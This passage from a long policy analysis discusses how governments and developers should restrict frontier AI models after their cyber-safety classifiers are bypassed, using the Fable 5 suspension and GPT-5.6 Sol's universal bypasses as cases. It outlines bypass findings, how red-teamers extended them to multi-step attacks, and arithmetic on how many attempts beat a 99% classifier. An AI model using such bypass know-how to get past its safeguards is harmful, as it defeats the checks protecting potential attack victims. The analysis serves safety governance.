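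Outside reviewers have found such policies weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from established risk management, with results from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. Some companies have since replaced the versions SaferAI assessed, but reviews of newer versions also find weaknesses. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

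None of the three policies ties the company's response to the severity of a bypass. Their vague wording has a reasonable defence, because a rule requiring withdrawal after any bypass would have taken Fable 5 offline for a finding that may have given attackers nothing new. A company could also avoid that outcome with a specific rule based on severity, such as a promise to decide within 24 hours whether to restrict a model after any bypass that gives attackers a large capability gain.

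### California's incident rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of these promises enforceable. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised to investigate failed safeguards could face a penalty for not doing so, but it wouldn't face one for leaving the model online unless it had also promised to restrict access. The Act therefore gives developers some reason to limit what they promise.

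OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting those risks might no longer hold. A developer could use such a list to specify in advance which kinds of bypass would lead it to restrict access. For incidents after release, OpenAI says only that its response teams will contain them "if necessary". The document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

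Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act lists four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
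- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A classifier bypass does not fit any of these unless it leads to harm. Even then, the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude an attack in which a criminal uses a bypassed model but directs every step.

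The definition of catastrophic risk also sets a partial baseline by excluding information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Such sources include search engines and textbooks, but not a rival's chatbot. The exclusion would therefore not cover Anthropic's main argument about Fable 5, that GPT-5.5 and other models could do the same.

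California cannot use the Act to order a developer to withdraw a model. Incident reports made under the Act may help officials learn from past failures, but officials will receive most of them after the harm has occurred.

### The June executive order and CAISI

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme for developers of such models to give the government access up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system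 for early government access*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that developers may also work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access.

The order creates no power to withdraw a model. Converge Digest reports that it explicitly cannot be read as requiring developers to get a licence, permit or clearance before they build or release a model. The order's early-access scheme is also meant for use before release, when outsiders have had little chance to find a bypass.

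CAISI has no power to order a withdrawal either. It tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It can tell another part of the government that a safeguard has failed, but it relies on developers for access to their models and on other agencies for enforcement.

When the Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 directive on 12 June, the 60 days had barely begun, so the voluntary scheme did not yet exist. The testing body could only advise, but the administration could impose export controls the same afternoon. This may partly explain why it chose export control law, even though it was so doubtful that the law fit.

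### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in 2025, that developers can use to show that they comply.

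The Code comes closest to requiring developers to restrict a model after a bypass. Developers that sign it agree to use safeguards that withstand attempts to bypass them, and to keep offering a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are no longer acceptable, they must act, which can mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". However, each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. A developer that finds that a bypass adds almost no capability can conclude that the risk has not changed.

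The Code also requires a developer to reassess when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The developer must then update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Serious incidents and near misses can be grounds under the Code, so a broad bypass could require an update before anyone is harmed.

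The duty to report a serious incident, by contrast, applies only after certain kinds of harm. The first report is due within two days if a model's involvement leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it leads to a death. Like California's rule, it would not have covered Amazon's finding.

If a developer doesn't act, the Commission may ask it under Article 93 of the Act to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

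Under the Act, the Commission can first gather evidence by demanding documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can prompt such testing by issuing a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before asking for any measure. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

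Article 93 is unclear about how much evidence the Commission needs. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, which are more drastic, the article sets only the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer would probably argue that these measures need at least as much evidence. EU law's general principle of proportionality supports that argument, but Article 93 does not state such a requirement.

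On the public evidence, Amazon's finding would have been a weak case for withdrawing the model under Article 93. The Commission would have had to explain why the model posed a risk at EU level when, according to Anthropic, several other models on sale in the EU could produce the same output. A bypass that allowed complete attacks on hospital networks would be a much stronger case.

### Reasons, hearings and appeals

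Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU product-safety law already gives to manufacturers. The June directive came with far fewer.

| | EU, Article 93 | US export-control directive, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The Commission must state the exact grounds | The letter gave no specific details of the concern, according to Anthropic |
| Hearing | At least 10 working days to respond; in urgent cases, a hearing as soon as possible afterwards | No formal hearing; telephone calls on the day |
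| Time limit on the restriction | None in the article | None made public |
| Appeal | To the EU courts | To the head of the bureau that runs export controls; the law excludes most ordinary court review |

The right to respond before a measure takes effect may be of little use after a bypass. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, four days before the US government lifted its controls. If the Commission had waited that long, the repair might have been nearly ready before the restriction began. In a serious case, the Commission would almost certainly use the urgency exception, so the hearing after the measure would matter most.

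Neither procedure sets a date on which a restriction ends unless officials renew it. The EU rules require a prompt review after an urgent measure, but "prompt" could mean days or months.

### Acting before the proof is complete

Anthropic supports giving government the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process, and its scaling policy describes what this might look like. It would like third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. The developer would bear the burden of proof. The process would also apply to competitors, so a government could not easily single out one company.

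A process like this would suit decisions about releasing a model, but it could be too slow for a bypass that is already spreading. Comparing models reliably can take weeks, while an attacker can copy a published technique in minutes. Officials who wait for proof may therefore not act until people have been harmed, for example by an attack on a power grid. That harm would be irreversible, unlike a mistaken restriction, which a government can lift.

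Restricting access can be worthwhile even if officials think serious harm is unlikely. Suppose a two-week restriction would cost defenders and other users $50 million, and an attack made possible by the bypass would cost $2 billion. If the restriction would certainly prevent the attack, it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 2.5% (50 ÷ 2,000). But if attackers could use another model in four cases out of five, the restriction would prevent only a fifth of the expected harm, and the chance would have to exceed 12.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that even an emergency decision needs a rough estimate of how much harm would occur despite the restriction.

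Developers already take precautions on incomplete evidence. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. The industry would find it hard to insist that a government may never do the same.

The main objection is that officials can call almost anything urgent and have little reason to hurry once the model is offline. A mistaken restriction mostly harms defenders and other customers, while officials would take much of the blame for an attack they failed to prevent. In June 2026, the government did not relax any of the controls for two weeks, and it never published evidence that the bypass had given attackers anything new.

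A statute could allow fast action and still limit this danger. The government could restrict a model immediately if it gave the developer written reasons and the full transcripts the same day. An independent reviewer could hear both sides within two or three days. The bypass technique would have to stay secret until the developer fixed the safeguard, but the government could publish the general grounds for the restriction at once.

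The order should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless the government shows the reviewer that the bypass still gives attackers a serious advantage. Officials would then have to produce the evidence they had no time to gather at the start, instead of leaving the developer to persuade them to end the restriction.

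## Deciding which restriction the finding justifies

On 12 June 2026, Fable 5 went from fully public to unavailable within a few hours. Developers and governments can also choose from several milder restrictions. The right restriction depends on how much harm it would prevent and how much it would burden everyone else.

### From closer monitoring to withdrawal

The least restrictive response is to leave the product as it is and watch for the technique. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across many conversations for patterns of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. Monitoring barely affects ordinary users, but it helps only if the developer recognises the misuse in time.

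When monitoring points to a particular user, the developer can act against that account. OpenAI may block more of the account's requests, withhold the most advanced biology and cyber abilities, or suspend or ban it. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so OpenAI can stop one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI calls this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool" because its systems also flag some defenders. A banned attacker may also be able to open a new account, where the technique still works.

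A tighter classifier blocks the technique itself, so it affects every user. Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June 2026 blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI accepted the same trade-off before the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that summer. Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on OpenAI's earlier models, but on a deliberately hard set of examples, OpenAI's real-time checks caught only 80.6% of the high-risk cyber activity.

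Developers can make a strict classifier less annoying by offering a weaker model for blocked requests. Fable 5 passes them to Opus 4.8 automatically, while OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, choose to retry on a less capable model. This helps people whose harmless requests were blocked by mistake, but it won't stop an attacker if the weaker model can do the harmful task and doesn't refuse.

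A stronger restriction is to limit a capability to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders more help with work such as analysing malware and checking patches, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models, presumably to make it harder for criminals to steal their accounts. Anthropic applied the same idea more strictly by releasing Mythos 5 only to Project Glasswing members. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers.

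Suspension takes the whole model offline until the developer or the government is satisfied that it can return. Fable 5 appears to be the only leading model that has gone offline because of a bypass. Withdrawal is permanent, and no developer seems to have withdrawn a leading model for this reason. Withdrawing an open-weight model is impossible. Withdrawing a closed one would rarely make sense, since the developer can usually retrain the classifiers or bring the model back with fewer abilities.

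Developers do not have to try these measures in order. They can suspend a model first and switch to a milder measure as soon as one is ready.

### What the choice should depend on

Seven criteria bear on the decision.

| Criterion | Favours a lighter restriction | Favours a heavier restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other public models can do the same work | No other available model or tool can |
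| Breadth | The technique unblocks one task | It unblocks many kinds of attack |
| Evidence of use | Complete logs show no use by attackers | Attackers are already using it |
| Time to repair | Hours | Weeks, or nobody knows how |
| Reversibility of the harm | Victims can recover, for example from backups | People could die |
| Loss to defenders and other users | Many depend on the model | Few do, or they have a good substitute |
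| Effect of withdrawal on attackers | They would switch to an equally good tool | They would lose the capability |

The first and last criteria usually lead to the same decision, because both depend on what else attackers can use. They differ once attackers have obtained something from the model. If a model whose safeguards were bypassed has written a working exploit for a criminal, the criminal will still have it after the model is withdrawn. Warning the owners of the vulnerable software would then help more than any restriction.

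The range of tasks a bypass works on matters because, according to OpenAI's system card, a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. If the attacker needs a separate bypass for each step, OpenAI argues, the model performs worse and the attacker's costs grow exponentially. The company therefore concentrates on universal bypasses and worries less about those that work on a single task.

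This argument depends on what happens when a step fails. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the attacker has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each one. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. But if the attacker can retry each failed step, the attack takes about 111 attempts on average, which is hardly a deterrent. The effort required grows exponentially with the number of steps only if failures have consequences, such as a ban. Account bans should therefore be more useful against a narrow bypass, with which the attacker will keep failing, than against a reliable universal one.

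It is hard to find evidence that attackers have used a particular technique, but they do look for bypasses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have used them in hacking. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to bypass safeguards so they can get help from AI models with weapons and attack planning. A developer therefore can't assume that only the researcher who found a technique will know about it.

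### A worked example

The main criteria can be combined in a rough estimate of the harm that a bypass adds each day:

extra harm per day = attackers per day × added chance of success × loss per success

The added chance of success already allows for the other models attackers could use, so assessors should not subtract those again.

Take two invented bypasses. Two attackers a day use the narrow one, which raises their chance of success by one percentage point. Twenty a day use the universal one, which raises it by 20 points. Each successful attack costs the victims $5 million. The extra harm is

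- narrow: 2 × 0.01 × $5m = $0.1m a day
- universal: 20 × 0.2 × $5m = $20m a day

Suppose that suspending the model costs defenders and other users $3 million a day and prevents all the extra harm. A tighter classifier costs them $0.5 million a day in blocked work and prevents 90% of it. Monitoring costs almost nothing, and to be cautious we can assume that it prevents nothing either. The total daily cost, including the harm that remains, is then:

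| Response | Narrow bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | $0.1m | $20m |
| Tighter classifier | $0.51m | $2.5m |
| Suspension | $3m | $3m |

Monitoring is enough for the narrow bypass, because even the classifier would cost users more than it would save the victims. For the universal bypass, the classifier is the cheapest response, but the developer has to build it first. If that takes two weeks, suspending the model in the meantime costs $42 million, while leaving it online costs $280 million. The developer should suspend the model, then restore access with the classifier in place as soon as it works, because each further day of suspension wastes $0.5 million.

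At these costs, the classifier is the best response whenever the extra harm is between about $0.56 million and $25 million a day. The extra harm from the universal bypass is close to the upper limit, so a small error in the estimates could change the decision. If the classifier prevented only 85% of the harm instead of 90%, the total with it would be $3.5 million a day, and the model should stay offline. A small test could easily miss that difference.

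### How uncertainty can change the answer

When a report arrives, nobody knows for certain which kind of bypass it describes. If assessors think a bypass is narrow but see a 5% chance that it is universal, the expected harm rises from $0.1 million to about $1.1 million a day, which justifies a tighter classifier but not a suspension. At a 15% chance, the expected harm is just over $3 million a day, which justifies suspending the model until they know more or have a classifier ready. Testing the technique on a wider range of tasks may take only a few days, so this reasoning supports a short suspension, not an open-ended one.

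The number of attackers can also change overnight. If somebody posts the narrow technique online and 200 people a day start using it, the extra harm is $10 million a day. A universal bypass does less harm than that while it stays secret and one attacker uses it once a week, adding about $0.14 million a day.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest to include in the expected harm, because no test of the model can distinguish a daily chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Suppose the narrow bypass also makes possible an attack that causes $100 billion of damage. If the chance of that attack is one in 10,000 each day, it adds $10 million a day to the expected harm and justifies an immediate suspension. If the chance is one in a million, it adds only $100,000 a day and monitoring is still enough.

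Assessors can at least calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the suspension. A $100 billion catastrophe alone would justify it only if its daily chance were more than about one in 33,000. Assessors can then ask experts whether a chance that high is believable, given what the bypass unblocks. It seems far-fetched for a technique that produces patches for known flaws, but perhaps not for one that helps people attack the control systems of a power grid. Restricting access can also make a catastrophe more likely, if a defender would have used the model to find the critical flaw first. And money is a poor measure of deaths, so officials may reasonably demand a wider margin of safety when the harm is irreversible.

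### The universal bypasses of GPT-5.6 Sol

A few weeks after the suspension of Fable 5, OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available even though testers had repeatedly found universal bypasses of its cyber safeguards. AISI had tested the model in several rounds, reporting each bypass so that OpenAI could improve the safeguards before the next round. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal bypasses in every round, often within hours. Some let Sol work through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and the model seemed to keep its full abilities on public hacking benchmarks.

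AISI's testers had help that a criminal would not get, because OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policies, the written reasoning of the model that judges whether content is harmful, and the classifiers' decisions in real time. An ordinary attacker would probably need much longer to find a bypass, but nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

By the public launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the bypasses that AISI reported. OpenAI does not say how many there were or whether AISI confirmed the last repairs, and AISI expected further testing to find similar bypasses. In a similar earlier case, AISI found a universal bypass of GPT-5.5 after about six hours of work and could not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

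OpenAI also searched for universal bypasses, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The best one barely reduced the model's performance. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym benchmark tasks with the bypass and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the bypass at first succeeded on 10% of tasks, and on none after further repairs. Four private testing firms also looked for bypasses from 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. These results suggest that OpenAI can repair a known bypass fairly well, though AISI's results suggest that testers with good access will soon find another.

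The US government initially limited access to Sol. Mascellino (2026) reported on 29 June, in *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, that OpenAI had previewed the model to a small vetted group at the government's request. According to *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, a commentary on the launch, only users the White House had specifically approved could try it. Help Net Security reported in *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) that OpenAI expected to block or delay some legitimate requests during the preview while it refined the safeguards. By 9 July the model was broadly available. There is no public sign that AISI's findings prompted the preview, or that either government asked OpenAI to suspend Sol because of them.

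### Why the two models were treated so differently

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | One narrow bypass, by Anthropic's account | Universal cyber bypasses in every round of AISI's tests |
| Finder | Amazon, after public release | AISI, with inside access |
| What it unblocked | Finding flaws, and one exploit demonstration | Long tasks in finding flaws and developing exploits |
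| Gain over other models | None, in Anthropic's comparison | No published comparison |
| Repair | New classifier within about two weeks | Work on each reported bypass by launch; AISI expected more |
| Restriction | Worldwide suspension for more than two weeks | Limited preview, then general release |

The model with the milder reported finding got the heavier restriction, for some defensible reasons. AISI found its bypasses under controlled conditions and gave OpenAI time to respond, whereas hundreds of millions of people could already use Fable 5 when Amazon reported its technique. The model behind Fable 5 was probably also better at hacking than Sol. The security firm Irregular judged Sol only slightly better than GPT-5.5, and Sol still struggled with well-defended targets and complete attacks, according to Help Net Security.

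In the worked example's terms, both findings may have added little harm per day, but for different reasons. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the Fable 5 technique barely raised an attacker's chance of success, so it would have added little harm however many attackers knew it. The Sol bypass may have raised that chance considerably, but perhaps nobody outside AISI and OpenAI knew the technique. Attackers' ignorance is the less reliable protection, because one of them could discover a similar bypass at any time without telling anyone.

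On the public evidence, the severity of the bypasses does not explain why the government treated Fable 5 and Sol differently. A rule strict enough to suspend Fable 5 over Amazon's finding would have kept Sol in its limited preview for much longer. If the government tolerated Sol's bypasses because OpenAI was repairing them, it could have treated Fable 5 the same way.

The decision on Sol should not become a precedent for stronger models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed in every attempt. A universal bypass that left Astra's abilities intact would therefore give attackers a much more capable model than the same bypass of Sol.

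### What should trigger a restriction?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both most concerned about universal bypasses, so the natural rule is to restrict access only when a bypass is broad or gives attackers a large gain. Anthropic argued in June that a lower threshold would stop nearly every leading model. OpenAI says current models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets from start to finish, so broad access helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI makes money from broad access, but it also warns that defenders' advantage may shrink as models get better at attacking.

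A high trigger may also encourage people to report what they find. Amazon's report led to the suspension of a model made by a company in which it had invested heavily, and the next company in that position may be more reluctant to tell the government. But a high trigger also requires assessors to know how serious a bypass is before they act, and finding out can take weeks.

That delay is the best argument for restricting first and investigating afterwards, since officials can lift a suspension but cannot undo an attack. In the worked example, a 15% chance that a seemingly narrow bypass was universal was enough to justify a suspension, and on the first day it may be hard to be more than 85% sure that a bypass is narrow. Commerce Secretary Lutnick seemed to take a related view when he lifted the controls on Fable 5. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve"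 the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" implies that such a model needs the government's consent to be on the market.

But the policy becomes very expensive if reports are frequent. If a credible report arrived every two weeks and each led to a three-day suspension, the model would be offline more than a fifth of the time, and each suspension would cost users $9 million at the prices in the example. A rival or a hostile government could also shut down a model by publishing a plausible claim. Under a strict version of the rule, Pliny's disputed screenshots would have taken Fable 5 offline a day after its launch. Restricting first is easier to defend if it applies only to the most capable models, and only after someone has reproduced the bypass on the live product and shown that it unblocks something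 dangerous.

A third proposal is for the developer and the government to agree in writing, before a model is released, which findings would lead to which restrictions and how quickly. They would decide before either knew whose product was at stake or how inconvenient the restriction would be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that their proposed clearinghouse would also give regulators a basis for setting mandatory repair deadlines.

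Planning ahead would also make the milder measures available when they are needed. If Anthropic had already verified a large group of users by June, it might have been able to keep Fable 5 running for them.

Some of what such triggers need already exists. With its July test of four models, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* stresses that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. FAR.AI presents it as a baseline for safeguards, but a government could decide to restrict any highly capable model that fails it. Judging by FAR.AI's other results, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have been at greater risk of restriction than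 Fable 5.

Anthropic has said it will begin to deploy preliminary measures against the most severe bypasses as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a bypass that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and that is very late to start. The company did not say what the measures would be or what would trigger them for less severe bypasses.

Triggers written in advance can go out of date quickly. Rules written for Sol in July would not have covered what AISI later measured in Astra. A developer may also design its safeguards to pass the listed tests and neglect everything else. The parties could review the triggers with each major release and keep a power to act on findings the triggers do not cover, although officials could abuse that power.

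A government that agrees on triggers in advance must still decide how strict they should be. For models that can attack well-defended networks, it could restrict access as soon as a bypass is found. For weaker models, it could restrict access only if the bypass is broad or high-gain.

### Facts that would help to decide

The case for restricting first depends heavily on how often a bypass that looks narrow turns out to be broad. Suspending a model every time would be wasteful if this happens once in a hundred reports, but if it happens once in five, waiting would be reckless in a case like the worked example. Developers could estimate the rate by checking how broad the bypasses in old reports turned out to be.

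The choice of restriction also depends on how soon attackers start to use a technique after a researcher finds it. If the usual gap is a month, a developer that needs two weeks to repair the safeguard can normally leave the model online. If the gap is a day, the developer needs a measure it can switch on at once, such as limiting the affected capability to verified users. Usage logs contain some evidence of how long the gap is, but only developers can search them.

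The cost of a suspension is just as uncertain. The $3 million a day in the example is invented, and no measured figure for Fable 5 appears to be public. Anthropic could compare how many vulnerabilities its customers repaired before, during and after the suspension. If most of them switched to Opus 4.8 and continued their work, restricting first costs less than its critics claim.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish the number of bypasses found in each model, their severity and how long each repair took. Long repair times would strengthen the case for preparing verified access before launch. If developers usually finished repairs within a day, there would seldom be a reason to suspend a model.

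## Checking the repair and restoring access

When a government restricts a model until its developer repairs a safeguard, someone has to decide whether the repair is good enough. On 30 June 2026 the US government accepted the repair to Fable 5, but neither the government nor Anthropic published the test the repair had passed.

### What a repair can change

A developer can retrain the classifier, train the model to refuse more requests, or change the product feature that the technique relies on. Retraining the classifier is usually the quickest repair and doesn't affect the model's abilities, because the classifier runs separately. Refusal training takes longer to check because it may also change the model's answers to unrelated requests. Changing a feature, for example by switching off a tool, can work no matter how the attacker words the request, but other users lose the feature too.

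*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic retrained a different classifier that summer. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the rules for what it blocks and permits, and asked internal and external experts to comment. They then wrote new training data based on those rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The work took several weeks and made the classifier more lenient. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. After Amazon's report, Anthropic had to make its cyber classifier stricter in about two weeks.

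Blocking the reported prompts does not show that the underlying fault is fixed, because the classifier may have learned only their wording and would miss the same request phrased differently. Amazon's technique was, roughly, to ask Fable 5 to fix code, so a classifier that has learned the general idea will also block programmers who simply want their code fixed. That probably explains why the repair increased wrongful blocks in routine coding.

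### Testing the repair

Five tests, in this order, would catch most bad repairs:

1. **The original report.** Testers repeat the exact prompts many times on the live product. If these still work, there is no point in going further.
2. **Reworded variants.** Someone who did not train the classifier writes new versions of the technique, and the developer keeps them out of the training data.
3. **Related tasks.** Testers try the technique on similar work, such as other types of flaw, in case the repair covers only the examples in the report.
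4. **Earlier bypasses.** Retraining can weaken a classifier against techniques it used to catch, so testers rerun the old ones.
5. **Ordinary requests.** Testers send a large sample of harmless work through the old and new versions and count the blocks.

Testing the classifier on reworded versions of the reported prompts is the best way to check whether it has just memorised the originals. If it blocks 99% of the original prompts but only 70% of the reworded ones, the fault is still there. A developer that trains the classifier on the failures needs new rewordings to test the next version.

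Detecting an increase in wrongful blocks takes a large sample. If the old classifier wrongly blocked 1% of requests and the new one wrongly blocks 2%, the new one interrupts twice as many people's work, but testers would need about 2,300 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Sending the same requests to both versions should reduce that number. The sample should include plenty of work close to what the classifier is meant to block, which for Fable 5 means debugging and code review.

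A small anonymous test that seconds0 ran before the suspension shows why a control is useful. Fable 5 refused 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 refused every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, although virology is presumably closer to Anthropic's concerns. The test measured the launch classifiers, so it isn't evidence about the later cyber repair.

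Testers also need to be able to see when a safeguard has intervened. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 at launch gave weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems and didn't tell the user. A tester who counted block notices would have missed this intervention until Anthropic made it visible after complaints.

### The new classifier and its costs

The figure of over 99% for blocking Amazon's technique comes from Anthropic, which adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop reported 99.9%, but Anthropic's post does not give that figure. The post also does not give the number of attempts or explain whether they included wordings the classifier had not seen in training. Supporting the claim would take about 300 blocked attempts in a row, or about 470 attempts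 if one gets through, by the same arithmetic as for a bypass that nobody can reproduce.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, so the repair may make little difference to the kind of work in Amazon's report. It probably does more to hinder someone who wants to extend the technique to tasks that Opus 4.8 cannot do.

The restored model was less useful to programmers. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that it scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, the company's set of software engineering tasks, about 10 points less than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, which fits Mercor's explanation that the new classifier caused the drop.

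If a task that falls back scores what Opus 4.8 would score, about half of all tasks would have had to fall back to produce a drop of that size (10 ÷ 19.5). That seems high. Perhaps switching models mid-task lowers scores more than using Opus 4.8 from the start. Kilo, a vendor of coding tools, warned that such a switch can happen unnoticed during a long job.

Mercor's result measures lost performance, and no direct count of the new classifier's wrongful blocks appears to be public. Earlier figures are a poor substitute. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, before the suspension, Fable 5 fell back in roughly 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but mostly on science questions.

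### What CAISI is said to have judged

Anthropic reports that CAISI judged the old and new safeguards favourably, but only on how hard they are to bypass. Anthropic does not say that CAISI checked the 99% figure, measured wrongful blocks or compared Fable 5 with other models. It attributes the comparison with other models to "our testing".

The verdict is weak evidence even about the repair, because it also covered the old safeguards, which Amazon had already got past.

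CAISI does not seem to have published anything about Fable 5. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the new executive order into effect. It was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that critics feared would allow the White House to alter or mute its findings.

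CAISI could probably have tested the comparison itself. In May, it announced that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, which a tester needs to measure a model's full lead over its rivals. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The government may therefore have results that would support or contradict Anthropic's claim.

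### How much protection is 99%?

Suppose the classifier stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 50% after 69 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 299. An attacker with a simple script could send that many requests in an afternoon. If the classifier stopped 99.9% of attempts, the attacker would need 693 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

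Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to classify the same request the same way. Sending one prompt 69 times may therefore be little better than sending it once. But a 99% average block rate could also mean that 1% of wordings get through reliably. Whoever finds one of those wordings can reuse it, and anyone who learns it will succeed at the first attempt.

Attackers also learn from their attempts, so they are much more likely to succeed on the last day of an effort lasting several days than on the first. According to SC Media, AISI's testers found a bypass of the launch version of Fable 5 in a few hours that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, they had extended it to multi-step harmful tasks. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, spent five days refining its approach until Opus 4.8, running behind an earlier version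 of Fable's safeguards, exploited a flaw in Firefox.

Monitoring helps the developer because failed attempts leave a record. In the table below, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each blocked attempt has some chance of getting the account banned. The last column shows the same policy applied to an innocent user.

| Chance of a ban after each blocked request | Chance of success before a ban | Accounts needed for an even chance | Wrongful blocks before an innocent user will probably have lost the account |
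|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 69 |
| 5% | 17% | 4 | 14 |
| 20% | 5% | 15 | 4 |

Even a 5% risk of a ban sharply reduces an attacker's chances, unless new accounts are easy to open. But automatic bans at that rate would also remove many programmers whose debugging requests the classifier flags by mistake. A repair that increases wrongful blocks therefore makes automatic bans harder to use, so the developer has to rely more on patterns across many requests or on people who review flagged accounts.

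### Conditions for lifting a restriction

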